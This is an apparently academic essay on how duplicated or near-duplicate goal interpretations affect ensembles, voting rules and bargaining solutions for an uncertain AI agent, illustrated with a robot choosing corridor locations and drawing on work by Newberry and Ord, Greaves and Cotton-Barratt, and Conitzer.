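| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* | Rough estimates | 30 | 0.59 | 1.65 |

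Choosing models from different families does not solve the problem. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.9, and each of the three most correlated pairs in the full panel combined models from different companies. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used simple classifiers to read from models' internal states whether they treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share depends on how often each model is wrong as well as on the correlation.

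An average over pairs of models can also hide cases where every model fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found that every model tested on a set of hard questions got the same 3% of them wrong. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation predicted 0.5%, although the study notes that this way of measuring correlation overstates the gap. Such failures would matter most to an agent that guards against the worst interpretation, because it avoids a bad option only if at least one interpretation gives that option a low value.

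### Methods that look for real differences

A program can search for different interpretations instead of leaving them to chance. One test uses CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run to the right-hand end instead of to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced the test, found that the mistake became rarer when the coin was sometimes placed away from that end during training.

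Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to recover both possible goals in *CoinRun*, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin, without giving any rewards in the new levels. Their algorithm, ACE, learned which situations had earned a reward in the original levels. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and compared the situations there with the earlier ones. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for each goal. The researchers tested four agents on 50,000 new levels.

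| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always heads right | 55.50% |
| Trained in the usual way | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of the two candidates | 65.42% |
| Maximises the coin candidate, after a person has chosen it | 71.70% |

The averaging agent improved on ordinary training without any human help, but its equal weights depended on ACE producing one candidate for each goal. If ACE had produced two versions of "reach the right-hand end", that goal would have received two thirds of the weight. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check why it produces only two candidates. The experiment also covers only one game with a known ambiguity.

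*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, a similar method for classifying images and text. Its running example is a program that learns to tell cows from camels using pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. The program could learn to recognise either the animals or the backgrounds. DivDis trains several heads that must all classify these pictures correctly, but whose answers must be statistically independent on unlabelled pictures from a new setting, such as cows on sand. Training the heads only to disagree would not be enough, because two heads that always gave opposite answers could still rely on the same feature. A person then labels a few of the new pictures, and the method keeps the head that classifies them best.

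Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of birds in which every waterbird in the training set appeared over water and every landbird over land. On the type of picture that each method handled worst, two DivDis heads reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two. Letting a person choose between the ordinary ensemble's members raised its score only to 36.0%, which suggests that neither member had learned to recognise the birds themselves. But on a task with photographs of celebrities, DivDis reached 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for an earlier method tuned with extra labels.

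The paper also defines two classifiers as equivalent if they give the same answer for every picture in the unlabelled set. Like the standard based on available options, this makes the count depend on what happens to be in the set. If the set contained no cows on sand or camels on grass, the animal classifier and the background classifier would count as one.

### What the number of members measures

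Researchers usually choose the size of an ensemble. Lee and colleagues used two heads in most experiments, but they used 20 in a simple task with points on a plane. Those heads produced 20 different boundaries, which together spanned the range that fitted the data, and the researchers could have sampled more from the same continuum. But if only one function fits the data, extra heads will not produce a diverse set.

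Kohli's effective number corrects for some of this duplication, but it does not count interpretations either. Ten noisy versions of R with independent errors would have an effective number of ten, although they express one interpretation. The result also depends on the situations we use to measure correlation. If we apply the formula to utilities instead of errors, R and F have a correlation of 1 and an effective number of 1 in the old corridor. In the new corridor, their correlation is −0.25 and their effective number is about 2.7, although there are only two interpretations on the list.

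How often training produces a reading partly reflects how easy that reading is to learn. In CoinRun, ordinary training favoured the right-hand end over the coin, and in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues it repeatedly produced reward models with the same flaws. One could defend counting every member of an ensemble by treating the ensemble as a sample, so that a reading produced four times as often as another might deserve four times the credence. This would be reasonable if training tended to find the intended goal more often than its rivals, but these results show that it does not always do so.

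An ensemble therefore contains at most as many distinct interpretations as it has members, and possibly far fewer. Any number of interpretations missing from the ensemble could fit the data equally well, and the intended one may be among them.

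## How does copying an interpretation change the result of a vote?

The simplest way to use a list of interpretations, whether a person or a training run produced it, is to give each entry one vote. The candidates are the robot's possible actions, and each interpretation's vote goes to the location it gives the highest utility. As with equal weights, {R, F} produces a tie, {R1, R2, F} sends the robot to location 5, and {R, F1, F2} sends it to location 4.

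Copying a voter is different from copying a candidate. *The Complexity of Cloning Candidates in Multiwinner Elections* (Neveling and Rothe, 2020) traces the study of voter cloning to the worry that people can vote more than once online. The economist Nicolaus Tideman's clone-independence criterion covers copied candidates, not copied voters, so a voting rule can meet it and still let an extra copy of R decide where the robot stands.

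### Following the most probable interpretation

Under My Favourite Theory, copying has the opposite effect, as it did with Sophie's two forms of utilitarianism. If R has a credence of 60% and F has 40%, splitting R into R1 and R2 at 30% each makes F the most probable entry, so the robot moves from location 5 to location 4. If every entry had a vote, someone who wanted the robot at location 5 would list many versions of R. If the robot followed the most probable entry, they would list only one version of R and several of F.

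Even a very large lead can disappear this way. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten varieties, and 10% in ethical egoism, the view that each person should pursue their own interests. Each variety of utilitarianism gets 9%, so egoism wins with 10%. In general, dividing an interpretation with credence p into n equal parts removes its lead once p/n falls below the credence of its strongest rival.

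In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) gives up the rule he once defended but still thinks this objection to it fails. He thinks the critic must be relying on one of two ideas. The first is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, which he rejects on other grounds. The second is that the varieties of utilitarianism belong together. If so, there is a correct way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it.

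But the critic can argue more simply that dividing R into R1 and R2 does not change the robot's beliefs about how good each location is, so it should not change the decision either. A credence-weighted average meets this requirement without any grouping. Gustafsson also suggests that a bias against finely divided theories may be fair when their versions differ in some arbitrary detail, because arbitrariness counts against a theory. This is reasonable for moral theories with an adjustable number, but it gives no reason to penalise R because someone described location 5 in two ways.

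### Choosing the option most likely to be permissible

My Favourite Option is the rule of choosing the option most likely to be permissible. Splitting an interpretation does not change the rule's result, but duplicating one can. If someone copies R, gives the copy another 60%, and then scales the credences down to total 100%, the total credence supporting location 5 rises from 60% to 75%.

Critics usually object that this rule ignores how much is at stake. Newberry and Ord illustrate the objection with Kira, who is choosing between three dishes for dinner and is unsure which of four moral views is right.

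| View | Credence | Permissible dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie, which she would enjoy most |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine with clams, lentil curry |

Kira should choose the pork pie under My Favourite Theory and the linguine under My Favourite Option, since the linguine has a 50% chance of being permissible, compared with 30% for the curry. But if only human welfare matters, Kira loses just a little enjoyment by choosing the curry. The other views imply that choosing the pie is seriously wrong, and one implies the same of the linguine. The curry is the only dish that isn't seriously wrong on any view.

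A defender of My Favourite Option could reply that comparing stakes across views requires a common scale, which may not exist. Gustafsson answers with a case that needs no common scale. Suppose someone has 50% credence in each of two theories and expects to read an argument that will raise their credence in one of them to 60%. After reading it, they will choose between a safe option, worth 4 according to both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 according to the theory the argument supports and 1 according to the other. My Favourite Option will recommend the risky option whichever theory the argument supports.

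If the first theory is true, the argument has a 60% chance of supporting it and a 40% chance of supporting the other. Always taking the risky option therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 according to the first theory and, by symmetry, according to the second. Always playing safe has a value of 4 according to both. My Favourite Option and My Favourite Theory thus both lead to a policy that is worse than playing safe according to both theories. The calculation doesn't require the theories to be moral ones, so we can infer that it also applies to an agent that expects to learn more about what its goal meant.

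### The moral parliament

The moral parliament is an attempt to handle moral theories whose stakes can't be measured on a common scale. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, presented it as a rough metaphor he had developed with Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. In Bostrom's example, egoism has 90% of the delegates and total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of happiness, has 10%. He expected the result to be a mostly selfish life with some donations to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would give up influence on other issues to secure the one they cared about most.

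Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, which Newberry and Ord call proportional-chances voting. An option with 10 votes out of 100 would have a 10% chance, so even a large majority has a reason to offer a small party something in exchange for its votes. Delegates can trade votes across decisions, propose new options or agree on a compromise. The option with the most votes actually always wins, but the delegates don't know this. A real lottery would risk choosing an option that almost nobody supports.

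We can give interpretations of a goal delegates in the same way. If R has 60 delegates and F has 40, splitting R gives R1 and R2 30 delegates each. All 60 still want the robot at location 5, so the delegates expect the same lottery and the final count is still 60 to 40. For the same reason, Newberry and Ord see no difference between giving utilitarianism 90 delegates and giving nine to each of ten varieties of it that agree on the choice at hand.

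This result depends on delegates acting as individuals. If each interpretation negotiated as a single party, the number of parties could matter, as it does in Nash bargaining, a standard model of negotiation. The parliament must also be large enough to give each interpretation a whole number of delegates. In a parliament of 100, an interpretation with 5% credence has five delegates, but if someone splits it into ten versions, each is entitled to half a delegate. Rounding down would leave the versions with no delegates, and rounding up would give them ten in total. Newberry and Ord propose enlarging the parliament until every share is a whole number, which here takes 200 delegates.

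### Near-clones that divide the vote

A more serious requirement is that the varieties agree on the current choice. Suppose the robot finds that location 5 has a near side, where the right-end sensor works best, and a far side, where the wall blocks movement completely. R1 and R2 now favour slightly different places.

| Interpretation | Delegates | Location 4 | Near side of location 5 | Far side of location 5 |
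|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| R2 | 30 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| F | 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the delegates vote for their favourite places, location 4 wins with 40 votes to 30 and 30, although 60 delegates consider it the worst choice. My Favourite Option gives the same result if each interpretation permits only the place it rates highest. Under a weighted average, location 4 loses because it scores 0.4, while each side of location 5 scores 0.57.

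R1's and R2's delegates have no reason to combine their votes, because they believe a lottery will decide the result. If they divide their votes, they expect a 30% chance of each side of location 5, which is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.57 to each group. If R2's delegates all voted for the near side, R1's expected value would rise to 0.6 but R2's would fall to 0.54. The delegates believe location 5 has a 60% chance in total however they divide their votes, and they don't know that the largest single block will win. Actually holding the lottery would preserve that 60% chance.

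The two groups could still negotiate an agreement if both valued a third spot at location 5 above 0.95, because a 60% chance of it would be worth more than 0.57. R2's delegates could also give way on this decision in return for support on another.

Trades like this require the parliament to consider several decisions at once, which Newberry and Ord also discuss for another reason. A parliament that decides one question at a time can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and its separate decisions can add up to a result that every theory rates as worse than some alternative. Considering the decisions together reduces this problem but also gives near-clones more to disagree about.

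For example, suppose R has 40 delegates and F1 and F2 have 30 each. If the delegates vote only on the five-location corridor, F1's and F2's delegates both choose location 4, which wins by 60 to 40. Now suppose they must choose a single plan covering both this corridor and one with six locations, where R's delegates favour location 6, F1's favour location 4 and F2's favour location 5. If the delegates vote for their favourite plans, F1's and F2's delegates split between two plans, and R's plan wins with 40 votes against 30 for each of the others. The robot then stands at location 5 in the shorter corridor.

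In this case a deal can reverse the result. The plan "location 4 in the short corridor and location 6 in the long one" gives every delegate what they want in one corridor. If getting their way in a corridor is worth 1, this plan is worth 1 to everyone. The lottery they expect without a deal is worth 0.8 to R's delegates and 0.9 to the others. So the parliament can cope with near-clones only when the options include a suitable compromise.

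### Voting under several names

Voting theorists have studied copied voters mainly as a form of fraud, in which one person opens several accounts and votes with each. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by doing this. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) point out in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* that majority rule is not false-name-proof, because if two people prefer B and one prefers A, the supporter of A can win by casting two extra votes. They also show that people can gain by entering many times in a random dictatorship, which draws one voter and does what that voter wants. Proportional-chances voting has the same weakness, because each extra vote raises an option's chance of winning.

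Rules that pass the test respond very little to what voters want. With two options, the best such rule is the unanimity rule, which chooses an option if it gets every vote and otherwise tosses a coin. Casting extra votes doesn't help anyone, because a single opposing vote is enough to force the coin toss. But this means that even 100 votes for A and one for B lead to a coin toss.

The drawback is even greater with more options. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) considered rules that treat all options alike, are false-name-proof and never reward anyone for staying away from the vote. He proved that every such rule chooses an option at random with some fixed probability, and otherwise draws two options at random and applies the unanimity rule to them. The locations in the corridor form ten pairs, and location 5 is in four of them, so even if every interpretation on the list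 ranked location 5 first, the robot would go there at most 40% of the time.

Conitzer's condition also covers extra votes that differ from the voter's own preferences. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, require only that nobody gains by repeating their own ballot, which is closer to the case of exact clones. They show that if nobody gains by staying away either, adding a copy of a voter never changes the result. The original voter must like the result without the copy at least as much as the result with it, or they would gain by repeating their ballot. The copy has the same preferences and must like the result with the copy at least as much, or it would gain by staying away. Since the voters' rankings contain no ties, the two results must be the same.

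This is what we want for R1 and R2. But Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that a rule with both properties can't treat all options alike unless it uses chance. We can see why in the corridor when the robot has to choose between locations 4 and 5. If copies make no difference, a list with 99 copies of R and one F must give the same result as {R, F}. Swapping the names of the two locations turns R into F and F into R, so {R, F} stays the same. A rule that doesn't use chance can then choose between the locations only if it has a built-in preference for one of them.

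More is possible when the options have a suitable structure. One of Bonifacio and Fioravanti's rules applies when voters choose a set of objects, such as which lamps to switch on in the corridor, and each voter's view of whether a lamp is good or bad doesn't depend on the other lamps. The rule collects the voters' favourite sets and counts each different set once, even if a thousand ballots name it. It then switches on every lamp that appears in more than half of these different sets.

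Even under this rule, a near-copy can change the result. Suppose one interpretation favours switching on only lamp A and another favours no lamps. Lamp A appears in one of two sets, so it stays off. If someone adds an interpretation that favours lamps A and B, lamp A appears in two of three sets and comes on. Lamp B appears in only one set and stays off, so the detail that made the added interpretation count as new has no effect on the result.

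### Padding the list

Only the person or program that writes the list of interpretations can enter one twice. Applying false-name-proofness to goals is therefore an inference, with the writer of the list in place of the dishonest voter. The writer should not be able to get a preferred action by adding entries.

The robot has some advantages over the organiser of an online election. A website often cannot tell whether two accounts belong to the same person, but the robot can compare two utility functions and merge them if they are identical. It can also use unequal weights, whereas the impossibility results assume that every ballot counts the same. If R has a total credence of 60%, adding an exact copy only splits that 60% between the two. This protection disappears if the writer also sets the credences, so someone else would have to set the totals for R and F before anyone divided them. Near-clones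 remain a problem under any rule that counts only first choices.

Another possible defence is to make additional entries expensive. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assume that each voter's first vote is free and each further vote costs c, as a fraction of what the voter would gain by winning. Their rule for two options chooses an option for certain if it gets every vote. Otherwise, the option with more votes wins with this probability:

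1/2 + c × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1.

Under this rule, an extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most c, the cost of casting it, so the voter never gains more than the vote costs. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the rule chooses the majority's favourite approaches 1.

The rule is vulnerable to groups that share the cost of extra votes. If each extra vote costs c = 0.15 and the vote is tied at two each, two allies can each add a vote and raise their chance of winning from 50% to 80%, so each gains 0.3 at a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that resists such groups, but it responds much less to the voters. With c at 0.1 and each voter favouring A with a probability between one third and two thirds, it goes against the majority at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

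For a list of interpretations, the cost might be requiring a person to review and justify each new entry. Otherwise, a program can write new descriptions with almost no effort. If c were 0.001, an option opposed by even one entry would need a lead of 500 entries to be sure of winning, and if c were zero, the rule would become the unanimity rule again. A cost also doesn't stop duplicates listed in good faith from changing the result. With c at 0.15, replacing {R, F} with {R1, R2, F} raises location 5's chance from 50% to 65%.

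## How does copying an interpretation change the result of a bargain?

A vote sends the robot to a single location, so one extra entry on the list can decide the result. In a bargain, the parties can agree to split the robot's time between locations. Suppose the robot spends a share x of its day at location 5 and the rest at location 4, and that the value of being in the right place is proportional to the time spent there. The plan then has utility x for R and 1 − x for F. If the parties fail to agree, the robot stays at location 1. This disagreement point has utility 0 for every party.

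### The Nash solution

The standard solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is to choose the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. For {R, F} the product is x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 1/2. With k copies of R, each copy's gain is a separate factor, so the product becomes xᵏ(1 − x). Its slope is

xᵏ⁻¹ × (k − (k + 1)x),

which is positive when x is below k/(k + 1) and negative when x is above it. The robot therefore spends k/(k + 1) of its time at location 5, which is 2/3 with two copies of R, 4/5 with four and 99% with 99.

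Some investors behave in the same way. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd mentions evidence that people offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, and that similar people often put four fifths into stocks when offered four stock funds and one bond fund.

The Nash solution avoids the scale and zero-point problems of weighted averages and maximin. Multiplying F's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the best x stays the same. Adding 2 to F's utilities also adds 2 to F's value for the disagreement point, so F's gains don't change. The interpretations therefore don't need a common scale, but the number of copies still affects the result.

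### Weighting the parties

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat moral theories as the parties to a bargain. They use a weighted version of the Nash solution, which maximises the product of

(uᵢ − dᵢ)^pᵢ

over all parties i, where uᵢ is the party's utility, dᵢ is its value for the disagreement point and pᵢ is its weight. They set the weight equal to the credence in the theory. If R has 60% and F has 40%, the product is x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4, which is largest at x = 0.6. In general, when two parties want opposite things and the disagreement point is the worst result for each, every party gets a share equal to its weight.

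Greaves and Cotton-Barratt remark that this solution is clone-independent because exponents add. If someone splits R into R1 and R2 with 30% each, the product contains x^0.3 × x^0.3, which is still x^0.6. Their remark concerns identical copies of a moral theory, but we can infer that it also holds for interpretations of a goal, because the formula uses only utilities, disagreement values and weights. However, clone independence depends on how the weights are assigned. If R1 and R2 each get R's full weight of 0.6, the exponents become 1.2 and 0.4, and the robot spends 75% of its time at location 5.

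Copying an interpretation has the same effect on a bargain as giving it more weight. Nash's symmetry condition requires equal treatment of parties in identical positions. *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (Kalai, 1977) proves that the solutions that meet all of Nash's conditions except symmetry are exactly those that arise from the symmetric solution by replicating the parties. For example, weights of 60% and 40% give the same result as three copies of R and two of F, because x³(1 − x)² is also largest at x = 3/5. An agent that gives every entry an equal exponent therefore still weights R and F, by the number of times each appears in its list.

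The weighted solution is equivalent to maximising the sum of pᵢ × log(uᵢ − dᵢ), which is a weighted average of logarithms, so it handles splitting as well as an ordinary weighted average does. Unlike an ordinary average, it favours compromise, because an extra hour adds less to a party's logarithm the more hours the party already has. With credences of 60% and 40%, an ordinary average of the utilities is 0.4 + 0.2x, so a robot maximising it would spend all its time at location 5.

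Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer the ordinary average, partly because the Nash solution oddly counts dividing the robot's time 60/40 as equal to a single lottery with a 60% chance that the robot always stands at location 5. They doubt that people who want to split a charitable budget between two causes would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole sum.

The shape of a utility function can have the same effect as copying. Lloyd points out that credences of 60% and 40% usually don't lead to a 60/40 division if one party's utility is not proportional to its share. Suppose R's utility is the square root of x, so that the first hours at location 5 matter most. R's credence of 0.6 turns this into x^0.3, as if R had half its weight, and the robot spends only 43% of its time there. If R's utility is x², the exponent is 1.2 and the result is 75%, the same as if R had been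 duplicated. A designer could therefore favour location 5 by changing how R values part of a day, without adding an entry.

Lloyd's alternative gives each theory a share of the available resources in proportion to its credence, and the theory can use or trade that share. Under this approach, R would control 60% of the robot's time whatever the shape of its utility function. If R1 and R2 each controlled 30%, both would use their time to keep the robot at location 5.

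### Solutions that ignore exact copies

Some other bargaining solutions are unaffected by exact duplicates even without weights. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes one for two parties, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have achieved. R and F could each gain at most 1, so the solution requires x = 1 − x, which gives x = 1/2. Adding R2 only requires that R2's fraction equal R1's, which is already true, so x stays at 1/2.

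The egalitarian solution gives every party the same gain, so it also gives x = 1/2 with any number of exact copies. But it depends on the scale of the utilities. If we multiply F's utilities by ten, equal gains require x = 10(1 − x), and the robot spends 91% of its time at location 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution stays at 1/2 because F's largest possible gain also rises tenfold. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, makes the same distinction between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, which don't depend on the scale of the utilities, and the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, which do.

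The utilitarian solution maximises the sum of the utilities. For {R, F} the sum is x + (1 − x) = 1, so every division of time is equally good. For {R1, R2, F} the sum is 1 + x, so the robot spends all its time at location 5. A single duplicate has a larger effect here than in the Nash solution, which always gives F some of the time.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions have their own drawback, because they don't depend on credence and would give F half the robot's time even if F had a credence of 1%. *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, by Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, gives a weighted version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, in which each party's gain is proportional to its weight multiplied by its largest possible gain. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, this gives x = 0.6. But if someone splits R into two parties with weights of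 0.3 each, the gains of R1, R2 and F must be in the ratio 3 : 3 : 4. R1 and R2 both gain x from the same hours, so x : (1 − x) is 3 : 4, and location 5's share falls to 43%. Splitting R into ten equal parties would reduce it to 13%.

The table shows location 5's share of the robot's time when R and F start with equal weights. The egalitarian row uses a weighted version that makes gains proportional to weights.

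| Solution | {R, F} | R duplicated (equal weights for R1, R2 and F) | R split (weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Egalitarian | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Sum of utilities | Any share | 1 | Any share |

Adding weights makes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution vulnerable to splitting but protects the Nash solution from it. An agent that uses credences as weights therefore needs a solution that adds up the weights of parties who want the same thing.

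### How the disagreement point can bring copies back

Interpretations don't really negotiate, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. For moral theories, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several possible disagreement points: the lowest value each party could get from any option, the result of doing nothing, or a random dictator, which is a lottery whose winner decides what to do.

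If a random dictator sets the disagreement point, the result can depend on the number of copies even when the exponents don't. Suppose each entry is equally likely to be the dictator. For {R, F}, each location has a 50% chance, so the disagreement point is worth 1/2 to both parties. For {R1, R2, F}, it is worth 2/3 to each of R1 and R2 and 1/3 to F. The only division of time that leaves nobody worse off than this is x = 2/3, so that is the result whatever the exponents are. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions also move to 2/3, because there are no gains to share.

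Greaves's slides on *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* use the Nash solution to make the moral parliament more precise. Their disagreement point is a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals its credence, so copying an interpretation no longer changes the result. If R1 and R2 have credence 1/4 each and F has 1/2, location 5 still has a 50% chance in the lottery and gets half the robot's time. Each copy must therefore have only its share of the original credence in the disagreement point as well as in the exponents.

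Copying has less effect when a good compromise is available. Suppose R and F both value a spot between the two locations at 0.7, as in an example by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt. If the disagreement point is 0, the weighted Nash solution sends the robot to this spot whenever R's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. Duplicating R once raises its weight from 1/2 to 2/3, so the robot still goes to the spot. With three copies, R's weight is 3/4, and the robot spends one sixth of its time at location 5 and the rest at the spot. But if the disagreement point is a lottery with one ticket per entry, the robot spends about 21% of its time at location 5 after just one duplication, even if the two copies of R get a weight of 1/4 each and F keeps 1/2.

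The disagreement point can outweigh even a very large difference in credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a theory with little credence can determine the outcome if failing to agree would be far worse for its rival. For example, suppose R has 99% credence, F has 1%, and the disagreement point is the lowest value each party could get. The robot spends 99% of its time at location 5. Now suppose the robot could also go to a pit, which is worth −100 to R and 0 to F. R's disagreement point falls to −100, so R gains 100 from location 4 and 101 from location 5. This difference is now too small to matter much, and the robot spends all its time at location 4, even though neither party would have chosen the pit.

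Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would avoid such cases by taking the lowest values only from options on the Pareto frontier, where no change could benefit one party without harming another. Location 4 is better than the pit for both parties, so the pit would have no effect.

### Why merging is different for people

Economists have also studied the reverse of copying, in which several parties merge into one. Suppose three people can share a dollar if they all agree on how to divide it, and otherwise get nothing. Under the symmetric Nash solution, each gets 1/3. If two of them bargain as a single party, that party and the third person each get 1/2. The two who merged then get 1/4 each, which is less than they would get by bargaining separately.

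This is the joint-bargaining paradox, which the economist John Harsanyi described in 1977. Chae and Heidhues (2004), in *A group bargaining solution*, apply the Nash solution both within and between groups, and find that people can lose by joining a group when no one can gain anything unless everyone agrees. They explain that the members trade their separate "rights to talk" for a single one, which strengthens outsiders' position.

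Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, defines the right to talk as the chance to make a proposal. In an earlier model of his, every group had the same chance regardless of size. In one example, two people who expected about 1.135 each on their own could expect only 1.125 each as a group. Making a group's chance proportional to its size raised this to 1.167, so merging became worthwhile.

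The paradox is a problem for people because each wants their own share of the money. A dollar that goes to one member of a group can't also go to another, so there is a case for giving a larger group more. But the same outcome satisfies every clone of a goal, so an hour at location 5 completely satisfies both R1 and R2. When someone merges R1 and R2, location 5's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2 because the robot no longer counts one interpretation twice, and nobody loses income.

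Exact copies don't change the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) shows that copying does change it if a party's copies can divide its gain between them. If R1 and R2 each wanted their own hours at location 5, equal fractions would give each of the three parties 1/3 of the robot's time, so location 5 would get 2/3. *Replication invariance on NTU games* (Calvo Ramón, García and Zarzuelo, 2001) calls the two kinds of replication "conflictual" and "non-conflictual", and exact clones of a goal are non-conflictual.

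Chae and Heidhues's solution gives the right result for clones that someone has already identified. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, show that it is a weighted Nash solution in which each member of a group of c has an exponent proportional to 1/c. If R1 and R2 form a group, each has half of F's exponent, and the product is x^0.5 × x^0.5 × (1 − x), which is largest at x = 1/2. Chae and Heidhues derived the solution partly from the condition that a single representative can replace a group whose members are all alike. This condition produces the paradox when people share a dollar, but for interpretations it is close to a definition of clone independence.

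*Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) describes a family of solutions that lie between counting groups and counting members. In each, a group of c members has bargaining power proportional to c^α, for some constant α ≥ 0. The model concerns groups of people. If we apply the same powers to c copies of R against one F, location 5 gets c^α/(c^α + 1) of the robot's time.

| α | Two copies of R | Nine copies of R |
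|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Exact copies make no difference only when α = 0. At any higher value, adding copies of an interpretation increases its share, though a lower α means it takes more copies to get the same increase. For example, location 5 gets 90% of the time with nine copies when α = 1, but needs 81 when α = 0.5. When people divide a dollar, however, two who merge avoid a loss only if α is at least 1. The value that suits people who each want their own share is therefore wrong for copies of a goal.

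### Near-clones in the weighted Nash solution

In the previous section, R1 and R2 split the vote because each valued its own side of location 5 at 1 and the other side at 0.9, and location 4 won. The weighted Nash solution avoids this problem. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the robot spends 30% of its time on each side of location 5 and 40% at location 4. If y is the fraction of time spent at location 5, divided equally between the sides, R1 and R2 each gain 0.95y. The constant 0.95 doesn't affect which y is best, and the weighted product of the gains is largest at y = 0.6. A single R with a weight of 0.6 would have received the same total time at location 5.

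The result would be the same if R1 and R2 agreed much less. Let s be the value each gives to the side it likes less, so that s = 1 makes them exact clones and s = 0 means each cares only about its own side. The table gives location 5's total share for different values of s, assuming R and F began with equal weights.

| s | Nash, with R's weight split | Nash, with equal weights for R1, R2 and F | Kalai-Smorodinsky, unweighted |
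|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution changes gradually from ignoring the copy to counting it in full as the parties go from wanting the same outcome to wanting their own shares. The Nash solution with split weights stays the same, so the robot doesn't need to decide how similar R1 and R2 must be to count as one, though it does need to know that their weights should add up to R's.

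Near-clones can still affect the result when they disagree about a decision that also matters to their rival. For example, in the previous section's plan for two corridors, R has a weight of 0.4, and F1 and F2 have 0.3 each and disagree with each other only about the longer corridor. Suppose the robot can divide its time within each corridor and that getting all the time in one corridor is worth 1.

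If F were a single interpretation with a weight of 0.6, the plan would give R 0.8 and F 1.2. With F1 and F2 as separate parties, the best plan is location 4 in the shorter corridor and location 6 in the longer one, which is worth 1 to everyone. R gains because F1 and F2 can't both get what they want in the longer corridor, so they lose less by giving it up. Their disagreement is real, so it is reasonable for it to affect the plan. If they disagree only about something minor, the effect on R disappears. When the longer corridor matters only a tenth as much, R gets 0.44 whether or not F is divided. With F divided, R gets this from all the time in the longer corridor and 34% of the time in the shorter one.

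The result also depends on bargaining over both corridors together. If the parties bargained over each one separately, R would get 0.8 and F1 and F2 would get 0.9 each, so everyone would be worse off. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious weakness, because no practical agent can consider all its decisions at once. In their example, someone divides their credence equally between two moral theories and faces two choices, each of which matters much more to one theory than to the other. Deciding both together gives a compromise worth 9 to each theory, on a scale from −10 to 10. Deciding them separately gives two coin tosses, with an expected value of 0 for each theory. The result of weighted Nash bargaining can therefore depend on how finely someone has divided the decisions, even if it doesn't depend on how finely they have divided the interpretations.

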